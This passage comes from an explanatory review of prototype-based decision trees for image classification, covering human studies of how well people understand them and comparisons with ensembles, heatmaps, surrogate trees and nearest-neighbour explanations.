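In a second task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and said whether they believed it.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

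Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. They conclude that explanations create trust even when the prediction is wrong. The study can't establish this, because every participant saw explanations. The researchers left out a group without explanations, reasoning that its members would have had no basis for judging the predictions with the species names hidden. But people who assume that a computer is usually right would accept most of its predictions even without an explanation.

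The last column doesn't depend on that assumption. A general tendency to say yes raises both acceptance rates, but the difference between them shows how well people can tell right predictions from wrong ones. People could hardly tell them apart with ProtoTree.

Suppose a birdwatcher used these explanations to decide which predictions to accept from a ProtoTree that is right 82% of the time. Of 100 predictions, they would accept about 54 of the 82 right ones and 11 of the 18 wrong ones. The accepted predictions would be right 83% of the time, compared with 82% for all predictions, and the birdwatcher would have rejected 28 correct identifications.

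Participants in the four methods' studies still wanted explanations. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they preferred it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving. A single ProtoTree is about four to five points less accurate on birds than the uninterpretable models Nauta and colleagues compared it with, so many participants would presumably accept that loss. But they may have overestimated how much the explanations helped them understand. Their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they learned how they had done, and several said they had expected to do better.

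### Clear patches, unconvincing matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) raised several objections to HIVE in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. HIVE covered only two part-prototype models, on one collection of images. Its participants gave ratings on a fine scale, which people interpret differently. Its scoring of prototypes relied on species labels, although the participants didn't know the species. It used the models' default rectangles, which can include parts of the bird that the network's heatmap does not highlight. It also didn't show participants how strong each match was.

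The objection to the rectangles is the most serious, because the similarity fell so little when Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted the pixels that ProtoTree's default display ranked highest. The display may therefore have caused some of the participants' failures. The objection to ratings applies to the correlation of 0.06 but not to the 33.8%, which comes from yes-or-no answers. The objection about species knowledge seems weaker, since Kim and colleagues chose birds so that people would have to rely on the explanations.

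Davoodi and colleagues designed their own experiments around simple choices. They trained six part-prototype models, including ProtoTree, on birds, cars and a small set of cats, dogs and related animals. They also included ACE, a method that finds recurring image parts but does not classify images. They outlined the area where the heatmap exceeded 70% instead of drawing a rectangle. Participants on Mechanical Turk had to pass a qualification test before taking part.

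In one experiment, participants saw two prototypes from different models and chose the better one, both or neither. A good prototype had to show only identifying parts of the animal or car. In another experiment, they saw two pairs, each with a prototype and the region it had matched in a new image, and chose the pairs that showed the same thing in both regions. The table gives the results for four of the models.

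| Model | Acceptable prototypes | Convincing matches |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |

ProtoTree's prototypes were among the best, but people found only about a third of its matches convincing. On a path where four parts count as present, a reader would on average believe one or two of the matches. This agrees with the HIVE result and adds that the problem seems to be how the model matches prototypes to images, rather than the prototypes themselves. Attractive prototypes are therefore poor evidence that a model is interpretable.

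The 89.6% means less than "interpretable" suggests, because someone can agree that a patch shows a wing without knowing what about the wing the network responded to. The trees in this study used a smaller network than Nauta and colleagues' tree, so the exact figures might not apply to that tree.

In a third experiment, people tried to predict the model's decision from its ten strongest prototypes. They were right 96.0% of the time with ProtoPNet and 48.8% with ProtoPool. But each prototype came with a class number and a confidence level, so a participant could do well by adding up the numbers without looking at the pictures. The researchers also used only images whose top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision.

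Davoodi and colleagues left ProtoTree out of this experiment because its structure didn't fit the design, and wrote that HIVE had already found the tree structure interpretable. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the 86.5% came from a toy tree and the participants who worked with ProtoTree itself did poorly. ProtoPool's low score is also a reason for caution about ProtoTree. Davoodi and colleagues blame the score partly on prototypes that belong to several classes, and ProtoTree's prototypes are shared too.

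### Guessing the class from its prototypes

Nauta and colleagues compared ProtoTree to the game "Guess Who?". *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) reports a version of this game with 15 participants. It used ten classes of everyday objects and animals, so nobody needed expert knowledge. Participants saw the prototypes a model used for a class and had to name the class. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% of the time with ProtoTree.

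This test favours ProtoPNet, which learns separate prototypes for each class. Many of them show most of the object, so people can easily recognise the class. In a ProtoTree, the first prototypes on the path to a class may come from something quite different. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues noticed that all the prototypes on the snowmobile path except the last, which showed snow, would suggest an airplane.

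In the original game, "does the person wear glasses?" is a good question even though it doesn't identify anyone. ProtoTree's early prototypes could be defended in the same way, since they were never supposed to resemble a snowmobile. But the glasses question works because both players know what glasses are. When an airplane part counts as "present" in a photograph of a snowmobile, the reader has to work out what the two have in common.

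The participants also judged whether each prototype was useful for identifying its class. Only 20% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 27% of ProtoPNet's were judged useful by every participant. Even ProtoPNet's near-perfect score therefore came from a minority of clear prototypes among many doubtful ones. With 15 participants, the seven-point gap between the models means little.

### Showing several patches for each prototype

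Nauta and colleagues had suggested that showing more patches might help readers who can't tell what a single patch stands for. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this on people in *This Looks Like Those*. Their method, ProtoConcepts, represents each prototype as a ball in the embedding space instead of a single point. Every training patch inside the ball counts as equally similar to the prototype, so the display can show any of them, and the reader can look for what they share.

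About 50 people used each version of the explanations. For each of ten bird photographs, they saw the evidence for the network's two most likely species and chose the one they thought it had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with an ordinary ProtoPNet, where guessing would give 50%. The difference was statistically significant, but 62.1% is equivalent to knowing the answer only about a quarter of the time and guessing otherwise.

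People using ProtoPNet's explanations did no better than chance with two options here, yet they scored 54.5% with four options in HIVE. These results are compatible, because someone who could rule out the two least likely species but couldn't tell the other two apart would score 50% on both tasks.

Ma and colleagues applied their method only to flat models. It could in principle work in a ProtoTree node, which also measures distance to a point in an embedding space, and it would address the problem that both HIVE and Davoodi and colleagues found. But a path with eight nodes would then show perhaps 40 patches instead of eight, and readers already found the shorter version overwhelming.

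The design used in *DisParQ* (2026) would suit such a test. Its 120 participants saw what a prototype looked like, then saw a new image with four lettered regions and had to pick the one that the model had matched to the prototype. This task tests a single comparison directly, has an objective right answer and requires no knowledge of species. For a tree, some of the images should lack the part, because "absent" answers may decide the path as often as "present" ones.

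### How the size of a tree affects its readers

Experiments on ordinary decision trees show what people can do when the tests are easy to understand. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) used trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sort animals into classes such as birds and fish by features such as feathers and number of legs. Of the 69 respondents, 52 completed the 98-question survey. All of them were data-mining researchers, computing students or other IT specialists.

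| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Say which features would have to change for another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Find an unusual property of some members of a class | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

Following a path through the tree was easy, as it was in HIVE's toy example. Learning something from the tree was harder and depended more on experience. In the last task, data-mining experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%.

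The depth of the leaf a question concerned had the strongest effect. In the classification task, respondents took significantly longer to reach a deeper leaf in 13 of 18 comparisons, but they didn't make more errors. The total number of leaves mattered more for questions that required reading the whole tree than for questions about a single path. When respondents rated how hard entire trees were, their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and 0.57 with depth. This comparison included only 11 trees, none of them large.

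These results are a reason to judge the readability of a path separately from the readability of the whole model. A pivot tree with four levels and at most 16 leaves is only slightly outside the range that Piltaver and colleagues tested. A pruned ProtoTree has about 203 leaves, so their results are weak evidence about whether anyone could understand it as a whole. Its average path has 8.3 tests, while the longest path in their survey had seven.

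Two of their smaller findings are particularly relevant to prototype trees. People took longer and made more mistakes when they had to check a negated statement, and negation had a larger effect than a deeper leaf, more leaves or more branches per node. A ProtoTree path can consist largely of negated statements, since every "absent" is one. The respondents also strongly preferred a tree with meaningful names to the same tree with random ones. ProtoTree's patches have no names, so readers have to supply their own, and two readers may choose different ones.

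In an earlier experiment, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) tested business students who had never used such models. Larger models led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers, according to the summary in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014). The students also did better with decision tables, which list every combination of conditions with its outcome, than with trees or rules. The two studies may differ on accuracy because most of Piltaver and colleagues' respondents had at least some training. If so, the HIVE participants are more like the business students.

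People find small trees easier to use than neural networks. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants worked through decisions by hand with a tree, a list of rules or a simplified neural network. They were faster with the tree and the list, and rated both as more interpretable than the network. This is unsurprising, since using the network meant multiplying matrices by hand, and participants said they would have given up on the full network. The result supports the claim only for trees with readable tests.

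The display can also help lay readers. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, one participant called the decision tree "the most logical one", but others had difficulty even with a tree of two features and two layers. One suggestion was to mark the reader's own position on the tree. This is easy to do in a prototype tree by highlighting the path of the current input.

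### Comparisons with whole examples

Boundary trees and most pivot trees for images show whole examples instead of patches. There is little direct evidence on how well people use them. The evidence for boundary trees is the pilot study with ten people by Wu and colleagues, which didn't measure whether the trees improved anyone's predictions or decisions. Pivot trees appear not to have been tested with people. Their developers have compared accuracy and counted pivots and nodes.

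Studies of other methods that explain a prediction with similar cases give mixed results. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, concludes that rule-based and example-based explanations are persuasive and often make people rely on a prediction even when it is wrong. These explanations did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing only the model's confidence. This comparison is demanding, and it is the right one for a prototype tree because almost any classifier can already report a confidence score.

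*Comparables XAI* (2026) cites more favourable studies. In one, examples improved the joint performance of people and AI more than lists of important features did. In another, on sketches, comparative examples revealed a system's limits better than typical examples did. The second finding is encouraging for proximity splits, which compare the input with two contrasting cases, and for boundary trees, whose edges always connect examples of different classes.

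The choice of example also matters. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared ordinary nearest neighbours with neighbours chosen to share the features that matter for the predicted class. The participants, who didn't know the subject, rated how likely each prediction was to be correct.

| Examples shown | Rating of right predictions | Rating of wrong predictions | Average time |
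|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 4.35 | 2.83 | 15.7 seconds |
| Feature-guided neighbours | 4.33 | 2.49 | 12.9 seconds |

With either kind of example, people rated wrong predictions much lower than right ones, unlike the people who used ProtoTree in HIVE. This shows that laypeople can sometimes catch a classifier's mistakes by looking at similar cases. The better selection of examples improved their judgments further and saved time. The subjects and tasks differed from those in HIVE, so the contrast doesn't prove that whole examples work better than patches.

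Neither boundary trees nor pivot trees choose examples in this way. In the tree for mouth ulcers, a close match to an "aphthous" pivot can lead to a different diagnosis. The 2025 result suggests that a doctor shown such a pivot would find it harder to spot an error than one shown an example of the predicted class.

Examples can also help people foresee a model's mistakes. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with a program that drives a simulated racing car. One group of 25 people saw typical situations that represented the program's decisions, and another 25 saw no explanation. The first group was better at anticipating when the program would fail, although its members were no more confident overall. Because the experiment included a group without explanations, it gives stronger evidence than HIVE that the explanations themselves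 had an effect. The result may not apply to prototype-based decision trees, however, because this model had no tree and people can easily see why two stretches of road are alike.

A pivot tree with proximity splits would be easy to test in a similar way. Participants could see an input and the two pivots at a node, say which pivot is closer to the input, and follow that branch. Counting how often they agree with the tree at each node and how often they reach the same leaf would show whether people can use these splits on images. Comparing them with a second group that saw only the prediction and a confidence score would show whether the pivots help people catch errors.

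## Comparison with tree ensembles and with explaining a network afterwards

A developer who doesn't want to rely on one prototype tree can combine many trees, or keep a neural network and explain its predictions afterwards. Both options are usually more accurate than a single small tree. Whether the single tree is still worth using depends on how much less accurate it is and on what its reader gains from it.

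### A hundred trees instead of one

Random forests combine trees by voting. The other common method is boosting, which adds small trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues note in *Beyond TreeSHAP* that boosted trees often give the best results on tabular data, but that large ensembles remain black boxes. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the input's features. It might attribute most of a flower's score for Virginica to petal length, but it doesn't show the tests that led to the score.

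Cascione and colleagues compared single trees with ensembles of 100 on their 45 data sets. The table gives average F1 scores for one tree and then for 100.

| Method | Tabular | Images | Time series | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trees | 0.81 → 0.80 | 0.70 → 0.94 | 0.64 → 0.68 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Pivot trees, threshold | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.76 | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| Pivot trees, proximity | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.73 → 0.93 | 0.62 → 0.66 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
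| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Voting helps a lot on images, a little on time series, and not on tabular data or text. A reader of a pivot forest may have to follow 400 comparisons instead of four, and on tabular data the forest improves F1 by at most 0.01.

Pivot forests do about as well as random forests except on images, where the threshold version does worse. But the study limited every tree to four levels, and random forests normally use much deeper trees, so this was a weak baseline. A single proximity tree gives a readable path, but it scored substantially lower than boosted trees, by 0.07 on tabular data and 0.12 on text, even though the boosted trees had the same depth limit.

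The developers concede in a footnote that combining pivot trees into a forest "may hinder transparency". They suggest measuring which training cases contributed most to the forest's predictions, or extracting a simpler explanation from the forest, but leave both for future work. A ranking of important cases would show what the forest relies on in general, but not why it assigned a particular photograph to a particular class.

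The forest is also hard to interpret because each tree uses a random selection of the features, about 22 of the 512 numbers in an image embedding. If the same two pivots appear in two trees, a photograph can be closer to one pivot in the first tree and to the other in the second, so the reader would see the same pictures leading to opposite answers.

This kind of variation also makes forests accurate. When Cascione and colleagues trained each tree on a random tenth of the data, the threshold forest's score on images rose from 0.76 to 0.86, probably because the trees used more varied pivots and made different mistakes.

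### Boundary forests and groups of ProtoTrees

A boundary forest is easier to read than its size suggests. Mathy and colleagues used 50 boundary trees, each with a different root. Every tree returns one stored example, and the forest weights each example by the inverse of its distance $d_i$ from the input:

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\sum_{i \text{ in class } c} 1/d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}$$

Suppose three trees return a 9 at distance 1, a 4 at distance 2 and another 4 at distance 4. The weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the 9 wins with 57% of the total, although two of the three trees returned a 4. A display could leave out the paths and show only the returned examples with their weights. There are at most 50 examples, and fewer if several trees return the same one. The result looks like a nearest-neighbour explanation, and the trees only serve to find the examples quickly.

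On handwritten digits, the boundary forest had an error of 2.24%, compared with 3.2% for a random forest. The random forest did much better on DNA sequences, with an error of 5.7% against the boundary forest's 14.3%, and on seismic signals, with 23.7% against 40.6%. In both of these datasets, a few features carry most of the information, which is the situation Mathy and colleagues had warned about.

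With a learned distance, a single boundary tree misclassified 1.85% of the digits, a lower error rate than 50 trees achieved on raw pixels. Zoran and colleagues also tried using a forest while training the network, but it was slower and made little difference. A developer can therefore improve a boundary tree by adding more trees or a neural network. More trees give the reader more to inspect, though everything they use is visible. With a network, the display stays short because the difficult part of the classification happens inside the network, where the reader can't see it.

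Nauta and colleagues combined ProtoTrees by averaging their predictions.

| Number of ProtoTrees | Accuracy on birds | Prototypes | Accuracy on cars | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 82.2% | 202 | 86.6% | 195 |
| Three | 86.6% | 605 | 90.3% | 586 |
| Five | 87.2% | 1,008 | 91.5% | 977 |

Three trees provide most of the improvement. On birds, five trees match the uninterpretable models in the comparison, but on cars they remain about two points behind. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy comes "at the cost of explanation size". With hard routing, a prediction on birds involves up to 45 prototypes instead of nine.

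A reader may not need to follow all 45 tests. Most leaves give one species a probability near 1, so if three of the five trees choose the same species, the other two can't change the result. The paths through those three trees, with at most 27 tests in total, are then a sufficient reason for the prediction.

Each of the five trees also has its own separately trained network, so "black wing" may mean something slightly different in each. When the trees disagree, the reader sees plausible reasons for two species and has to accept the majority's answer.

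### Shrinking a forest

Another option is to compress a forest until a person can read it. Cascione and colleagues tried a published method that reduces a forest to stumps, which are trees with a single test. The method keeps each test in the forest that divides the training examples evenly enough. A test that sends 6 of 15 examples one way and 9 the other has a balance score of 6/15, or 0.4, so it is kept if the minimum is 0.3. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each stump and class, and adds up the weights to make a prediction.

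Compressing proximity forests left an average of 181 stumps and an F1 of 0.72 over all the data sets. A single proximity tree scored 0.71 with 12 pivots. On images, the compressed forest kept its score of 0.93 but needed 168 stumps. The researchers conclude that the method often fails to make the forest much simpler.

Unweighted votes from the stumps would be easier to follow, but they lowered the score for proximity forests to 0.50 overall and 0.36 on images. A stump has only two outcomes, so it can vote for at most two classes, and many of the image collections have eight or more. The weights are therefore essential, but with them the compressed forest is no longer much like a tree, because it adds up evidence from a flat list of comparisons, as ProtoPNet does.

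### Taking prototypes out of a forest

Instead of shrinking the forest, a developer can look for a few training examples that represent it. Tan, Hooker and Wells (2016), in *Tree Space Prototypes*, measured similarity by how often two examples end up in the same leaf. In a forest of $T$ trees, the corresponding distance is

$$d(x,y) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of trees in which } x \text{ and } y \text{ share a leaf}}{T}$$

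In slides on this kind of explanation, Karolczak (2025) gives an example with three trees. Two cases that share a leaf in two trees are 1/3 apart, and two that share a leaf in only one are 2/3 apart. The explanation of a prediction then has the same form as a proximity split: the input belongs to a class because it is more similar to one case than to another.

This distance avoids some of the problems with pivot trees. Features that the forest never tests don't affect it, and measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars doesn't change it.

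It also limits how much the forest's votes can differ between two similar cases. Suppose a prototype gets 75 of 100 votes for Virginica, and a new flower shares a leaf with it in 90 trees. Those 90 trees vote the same way on both flowers, so the new one gets at least 65 votes for Virginica, and the forest must also classify it as Virginica. The reader still doesn't learn which measurements made the two flowers similar.

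To find the prototypes, Tan and colleagues took one class at a time:

1. Choose an example whose closest neighbours mostly belong to the class and whose most distant ones mostly don't.
2. Stop if every example in the class is similar enough to this prototype.
3. Otherwise, divide the class into two groups of similar examples and repeat the search in each.

They tested the prototypes by giving each new case the class of its nearest prototype. The table compares their method, at one setting of the similarity threshold, with an older method that covers the training data with balls around chosen examples. Both methods measure distance using the forest.

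| Data | Accuracy, Tan and colleagues | Prototypes | Accuracy, covering method | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.93 | 6 | 0.97 | 26 |
| Diabetes | 0.70 | 8 | 0.75 | 456 |
| Glass | 0.47 | 18 | 0.70 | 119 |

On the first two data sets, a handful of cases did nearly as well as a very long list. On the glass data, which has six classes, the handful clearly failed. The covering method reached 0.70 there with the same distance, so the forest's measure of similarity was good enough, but the method needed 119 of the 128 training examples. Some forests may have no short summary. Tan and colleagues also didn't report the forests' accuracy, so these results don't show how much the summary loses.

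Tan, Soloviev and colleagues (2020) later extended the approach to boosted trees and found that classifying by the nearest prototype could match or beat the original ensemble. In their user study, people predicted an ensemble's output better from prototypes than from Shapley values. *A-PETE* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2024) automated choosing how many prototypes to show for a random forest.

Prototypes can match an ensemble's accuracy without explaining it faithfully, because two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. A developer can avoid this problem by replacing the ensemble with its prototypes, so that the nearest prototype decides the class. Otherwise, the prototypes are a post-hoc explanation, which is certain to be right only where shared leaves guarantee the ensemble's vote.

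### Heatmaps

The most familiar post-hoc explanation for networks that classify photographs is a heatmap. It leaves the network unchanged, so no accuracy is lost, and the user has only one picture to look at. But each heatmap covers a single prediction, and Nauta and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations can be unstable and contradict one another. A heatmap also shows where in the photograph the network responded, but not what it detected there.

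ProtoTree's boxes can mislead in the same way, but a visible path connects each test to the prediction, which heatmaps lack.

### Training a tree to imitate a network

A surrogate is a readable model trained to imitate an unreadable one. The idea predates prototype trees. Zoran and colleagues mention a 1996 method by Craven and Shavlik that builds a decision tree from a trained network. They describe their own work as related, except that they train the network and the tree together.

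Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a tree in which every node has a filter, an array of weights with one weight per pixel. If $x$ is the image, $w$ the filter and $b$ a constant, the probability of going right is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the choice more decisive. Each leaf holds fixed class probabilities, and the tree predicts from the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but they decided against it because every filter in the tree would then be part of the explanation.

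The tree learns from a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions, a technique called distillation. The predictions contain information that the labels lack. For example, if the network gives an image a 0.7 probability of being a 3 and a 0.3 probability of being an 8, the tree learns that this 3 looks a little like an 8.

| Data | Tree trained on labels only | Tree trained with the network | Network |
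|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Letters, described by 16 numbers | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

The 95.9% figure comes from several networks combined. Distillation closed about half of the gap for digits but only a sixth for letters.

Some of the filters are easy to understand. One node separates 3s from 8s, and its filter responds to the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. This test is clearer than those in most prototype trees because the filter shows exactly which pixels count. However, the example comes from a tree with only four levels. The tree in the results table has eight levels and therefore 255 filters, though a single path has only eight.

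Frosst and Hinton don't report how often the tree and the network agree, but the accuracies they report limit the possible range. For digits, the two disagree on between 2.45% of the images (the difference between their accuracies) and 4.03% (the sum of their error rates). For letters, they disagree on between 14.9% and 23.1%. For at least one letter in seven, somebody who used the tree to explain the network's decision would be explaining an answer the network didn't give.

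Rudin's objection would apply even if the tree and the network agreed perfectly, since Frosst and Hinton state that the tree "works in a completely different way" from the network. But they intend the tree to replace the network rather than explain it, and a tree that makes the decisions itself is faithful by definition. Replacing the network with the tree does reduce accuracy.

A boundary tree with a learned distance is more accurate than Frosst and Hinton's tree but harder to check. It classified 98.15% of the digits correctly, 1.4 percentage points more than their tree, and it needs its network to measure every distance. Their tree works directly on pixels, and a patient reader could check every calculation from the image to the prediction.

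*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) suggests that a tree might be able to imitate a network more closely. It presents an algorithm that uses a network's internal calculations as well as its outputs to convert it into a decision tree. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the running time stays manageable as the problem grows. But the guarantee relies on the network already representing the steps of a suitable tree internally, and a network that recognises birds may not do so.

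### Retrieving similar examples without a tree

A network's own embedding provides another way to explain it. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, compared each new image with the training examples at every layer of an ordinary trained network:

1. Run the image through the network and record the output of each layer.
2. At each layer, find the 75 training examples with the most similar outputs.
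3. For each class, count the neighbours that belong to other classes.
4. Compare these counts with those of some held-out images whose classes are known, and choose the class with the most support.

Suppose a network has four layers, and 280 of the 300 neighbours are 4s while the other 20 are 9s, so 20 neighbours contradict a prediction of 4. If 450 of 750 held-out images have at least 20 neighbours that contradict their true class, the prediction has a "credibility" of 450/750, or 0.6.

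The method was about as accurate as the networks it used, scoring 99.1% against their 99.2% on handwritten digits, 90.9% against 90.6% on house numbers and 93.6% against 93.4% on traffic signs. The neighbours' labels determine the class, so the neighbours are more than an illustration. As in a prototype tree, one can see how the class is chosen but not the reason for the similarity.

Credibility is a useful measure that the three kinds of prototype tree lack. It was below 10% for distorted images and images of unfamiliar classes, while the network's confidence was between 20% and 50%. A ProtoTree can confidently classify a car as a bird.

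The full explanation includes 75 neighbours per layer, so displaying only the closest five would leave out most of the evidence. Ordinary nearest-neighbour classification needs only the last embedding and a few neighbours, between one and five in the 2026 study by Cascione and colleagues. In that study, it was far more accurate on images than single pivot trees with the same embeddings.

### What the tree adds

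A prototype tree gives an overview of the whole model. Before using a tree of 25 digits, someone can print it, inspect every stored case, check the labels and remove any image that shouldn't be there. This would be impractical with 60,000 training images.

But a short list of examples has the same advantages. Cascione and colleagues tested a version of the covering method, which picks as few examples as it can while ensuring that the ball around each one contains mostly a single class. A nearest-neighbour classifier then stores only those examples. On image collections, it scored 0.93 with an average of 17 stored images, while the proximity tree scored 0.73 with 10 pivots. On the other three types of data, their scores were within 0.01 of each other.

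Another method scored 0.91 with only 11 stored images, each near the centre of a cluster, so the longer list doesn't explain the difference on images. The proximity tree scores lower even when it uses cosine distance.

The list is also easier to audit. It gives an input the class of the closest of its 17 cases, or takes a vote among the closest few. Removing a bad case can change the class only of inputs that had it among their closest neighbours, whereas replacing the pivot at the root of a tree can change the route of any input.

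A proximity tree with four levels requires at most eight distance measurements for each input, compared with 17 for the list. This would matter if people made the comparisons themselves, as they might with plotted time series. With photographs, they have to rely on distances calculated by the computer, which could just as easily sort the whole list and show the closest cases.

A tree has a stronger case over a list when there are many classes or when the questions are about parts. A list for 200 bird species needs at least 200 cases, while a ProtoTree classifies a bird with about eight questions. It can also combine a red chest with the absence of an eye stripe, which a list of whole birds can't express. These advantages depend on people being able to answer the tree's questions, which they have mostly failed to do so far.

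Cascione and colleagues recommend nearest neighbours with similarities to pivots when interpretability is the main concern and that kind of reasoning suits the task. They suggest single trees for users who want one structured explanation of the whole model.

The table puts the alternatives side by side. F1 scores are averages over the 45 data sets unless it says otherwise.

| Method | What the user sees | How much to read | Faithful? | Accuracy |
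|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pivot tree | A path through stored cases | Up to 4 comparisons | Yes for the path, but the distance is unexplained | F1 0.68–0.71 |
| One ProtoTree | A path through image parts | 3–9 tests | Yes for a hard path, but the boxes can be wrong | 82.2% on birds |
| Five ProtoTrees | Five paths | Up to 45 tests | As for one ProtoTree | 87.2% on birds |
| Boundary forest | Stored examples with weights | Up to 50 examples | Yes | 97.8% on digits, from raw pixels |
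| Pivot forest | A vote by 100 trees | Up to 400 comparisons | Yes, but too long to follow | F1 0.72–0.75 |
| Boosted trees with Shapley values | A score for each feature | One list | Only as a summary | F1 0.82–0.83 |
| Prototypes from a forest | A few typical cases | 2–18 cases in the 2016 tests | Fully only if they replace the forest | From a small loss to a large one |
| Network with a heatmap | A coloured photograph | One picture | Approximately | No loss |
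| Surrogate tree | A path through filters | 8 or 9 filters | Only if it replaces the network | 2–15 points below the network |
| Nearest examples at every layer | Similar training cases | 75 per layer | Yes for the vote, but the distance is unexplained | About the same as the network |
| Short list of stored cases | The closest cases | About 19 cases in the whole model | Yes for the choice, but the distance is unexplained | F1 0.76, and 0.93 on images |
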